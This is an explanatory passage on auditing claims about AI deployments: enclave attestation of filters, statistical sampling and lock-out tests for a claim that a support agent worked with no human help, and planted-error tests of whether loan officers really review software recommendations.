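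The system took about a third longer to respond on average and needed a larger server, which cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104. That is 18.5 times as much, but the yearly cost is about $1,680 instead of $91, which is little compared with the wages of one support worker.

Jin and colleagues also show how a company can attest to part of a system while keeping the rest private. They publish the filter's code, and the developer loads the agent into the enclave afterwards as a secret. The attestation proves that the filter ran but reveals nothing about the agent behind it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) suggests that a language model inside the enclave could inspect the private code and release only its verdict and a hash of the code it read. The auditor would then have to trust that model to recognise, for example, a few lines that forward difficult questions to a person.

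The hardware is weaker against someone who can open the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks published in 2025 that extract an enclave's secrets through a device placed between the memory and its slot. Machines in a guarded data centre are safer, so an attestation is worth more when a cloud provider holds the machine than when the company making the claim keeps it in its own office.

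### Auditing a claim of no human help

Suppose a company announces that its AI agent closed 50,000 customer-support cases in March "with no human help". The auditor first has to restate this as a claim that evidence could contradict, such as "no employee, contractor or supplier's worker wrote, edited, approved or chose a reply or an action between a customer's first message and the closing of the case". The customer's own messages do not count as help, and neither do help pages that staff wrote before March. A page does count if someone adds it to answer a case already in progress.

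The boundary also has to cover the cases the agent did not close. If 80,000 cases arrived and the agent passed 30,000 to staff, the claim about the other 50,000 could be true, but readers would need both numbers. Otherwise the company could improve its record by handing every difficult case to staff.

The auditor then asks for a list of all 50,000 cases, checks the total against the count held by the company's messaging provider, and draws 300 at random. The company should learn which cases were drawn only after it has handed over the list and a hash of its logs. If the company chose the cases, it could leave out the ones where people had helped, much as Nate allegedly gave investors' orders special treatment. Taking all 300 from one afternoon would be easier but could miss workers who help only at night.

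For each case, the auditor compares the agent's log with records of what people were doing. If a contractor opened a case at 14:02 and the "agent" sent an unusually apt reply at 14:03, the auditor needs to know what the contractor did in that minute. The auditor should get login records directly from the login provider and invoices from the contractors' agencies. Payroll gives a rough limit on how many cases people could have handled. If a case takes five minutes by hand, six full-time workers with 150 hours each could have handled at most 10,800 cases, or about 22 per cent of all cases. This limit holds only if the auditor has found everyone the company pays.

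Suppose the auditor finds no hidden help in any of the 300 cases. Let *q* be the true share of cases with such help, and assume for now that the checks always detect it. The chance of finding none in 300 random cases is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *q*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent.

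If the true share *q* were higher than that, a sample of 300 with no such cases would turn up less than one time in twenty. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, because for small *q* the chance of finding none is close to e^(−300*q*), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the same rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication.

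The checks will not catch everything, however. They might miss a reply that a worker dictated over a private phone, for example. If they catch only half of the hidden help, the auditor will find help in a random case with probability *q*/2, and the equation becomes (1 − *q*/2)³⁰⁰ = 0.05. The solution for *q*/2 is the same as before, so *q* doubles to about 2 per cent. To get back to 1 per cent, the auditor would need about 600 cases.

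In this example, 2 per cent is 1,000 cases. The audit could support a claim that people secretly helped in at most about one case in 50, but not that they never helped. A single confirmed case of hidden help would disprove "no human help", although the share of cases with hidden help might still be small. Finding one such case in 300 gives an upper bound of about 1.6 per cent on that share, if the checks catch every case.

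The auditor can estimate how often the checks detect help by planting some. A few cooperating workers secretly assist in 40 test cases, using methods that real helpers might use, and a colleague who does not know which cases these are runs the usual checks. If the colleague finds 20 of them, that suggests a detection rate of one half, but with only 40 trials the true rate could plausibly be as low as 36 per cent, which would raise the bound from 2 per cent to about 2.8 per cent. If the checks always miss a particular method of helping, no number of clean cases can rule out its use.

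Locking staff out gives the auditor evidence that does not depend on the company's records. In an older auditing standard, the PCAOB similarly treated what auditors observe or test themselves as generally more persuasive than what they learn indirectly. The auditor could pose as an ordinary customer and open 100 cases on normal days and 100 similar ones during unannounced hours when all staff accounts are disabled. Real customers would need another way to reach a person during those hours. The system should be able to contact only approved model services, as in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge.

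If the agent closes 90 of the 100 cases normally and 88 with staff locked out, the two-point difference is well within chance. A fall to 60 would be more than five standard errors, and the company would have to explain it. The cause might be innocent, such as a database that stopped working when the staff accounts were disabled, so the auditor should check why the cases failed.

The lock-out and the sample make up for each other's weaknesses. A company could improve its agent in April and pass a lock-out test in May, even though people had done much of the work in March. The sample covers March but relies partly on old records, which someone may have altered before the auditor saw them.

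### Auditing a claim of human review

Now suppose a lender claims that a loan officer reviews every recommendation its software makes. The lender again has to start by specifying which recommendations it means and what a review involves, such as comparing the applicant's stated income with the payslip. Here too, the lender controls the records, and an approval in the log shows only that someone clicked a button. But the auditor can create independent evidence by planting errors and counting how many the officers catch.

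The auditor adds 100 invented applications to the normal flow, each with a mistake that a careful reader would notice. In one, the payslip shows an income of £24,000 but the software has used £42,000. The officers know that tests happen but not when, and the lender blocks any payment on the invented loans. Before the test, experienced reviewers with plenty of time check the same files. If they miss ten of the 100 errors, those ten were probably too subtle to count against anyone.

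Suppose the officers catch 30 of the 100 errors. If a careful review finds an error 90 per cent of the time and clicking without reading never does, the share of files that received a careful review is about 0.30/0.90, or a third. Allowing for chance, the plausible range is roughly 24 to 44 per cent. The same score could mean that the officers skim every file and notice only the most obvious mistakes. The time each file stayed open would help distinguish these two explanations. If two-thirds of the files were open for less than five seconds, the officers probably did not read them.

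The auditor also has to check how often the officers overturned correct recommendations. An officer who overturned 30 per cent of all recommendations at random would also catch about 30 of the 100 planted errors. If the officers overturned only 1 per cent of the correct recommendations, they must have caught most of the 30 errors by reading the files.

Planting too many errors can make the officers look better at catching mistakes than they are. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* summarises research suggesting that people who trust an accurate system are less likely to notice when it fails. If the software normally makes one mistake in 1,000 recommendations and the auditor plants 20 in every 1,000, the officers may become suspicious and read more carefully. At one planted error per 1,000, a test with 100 errors would need 100,000 recommendations, which could take a small lender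 a year or more. The auditor may have to plant fewer errors and accept a less precise result.

Even if the officers caught all 100 errors, that would not prove that someone reviews every decision. By the rule used for the support agent, they could still miss up to about 3 per cent of such errors. At a lender that makes 20,000 decisions a year, officers might have approved several hundred without properly reviewing them.
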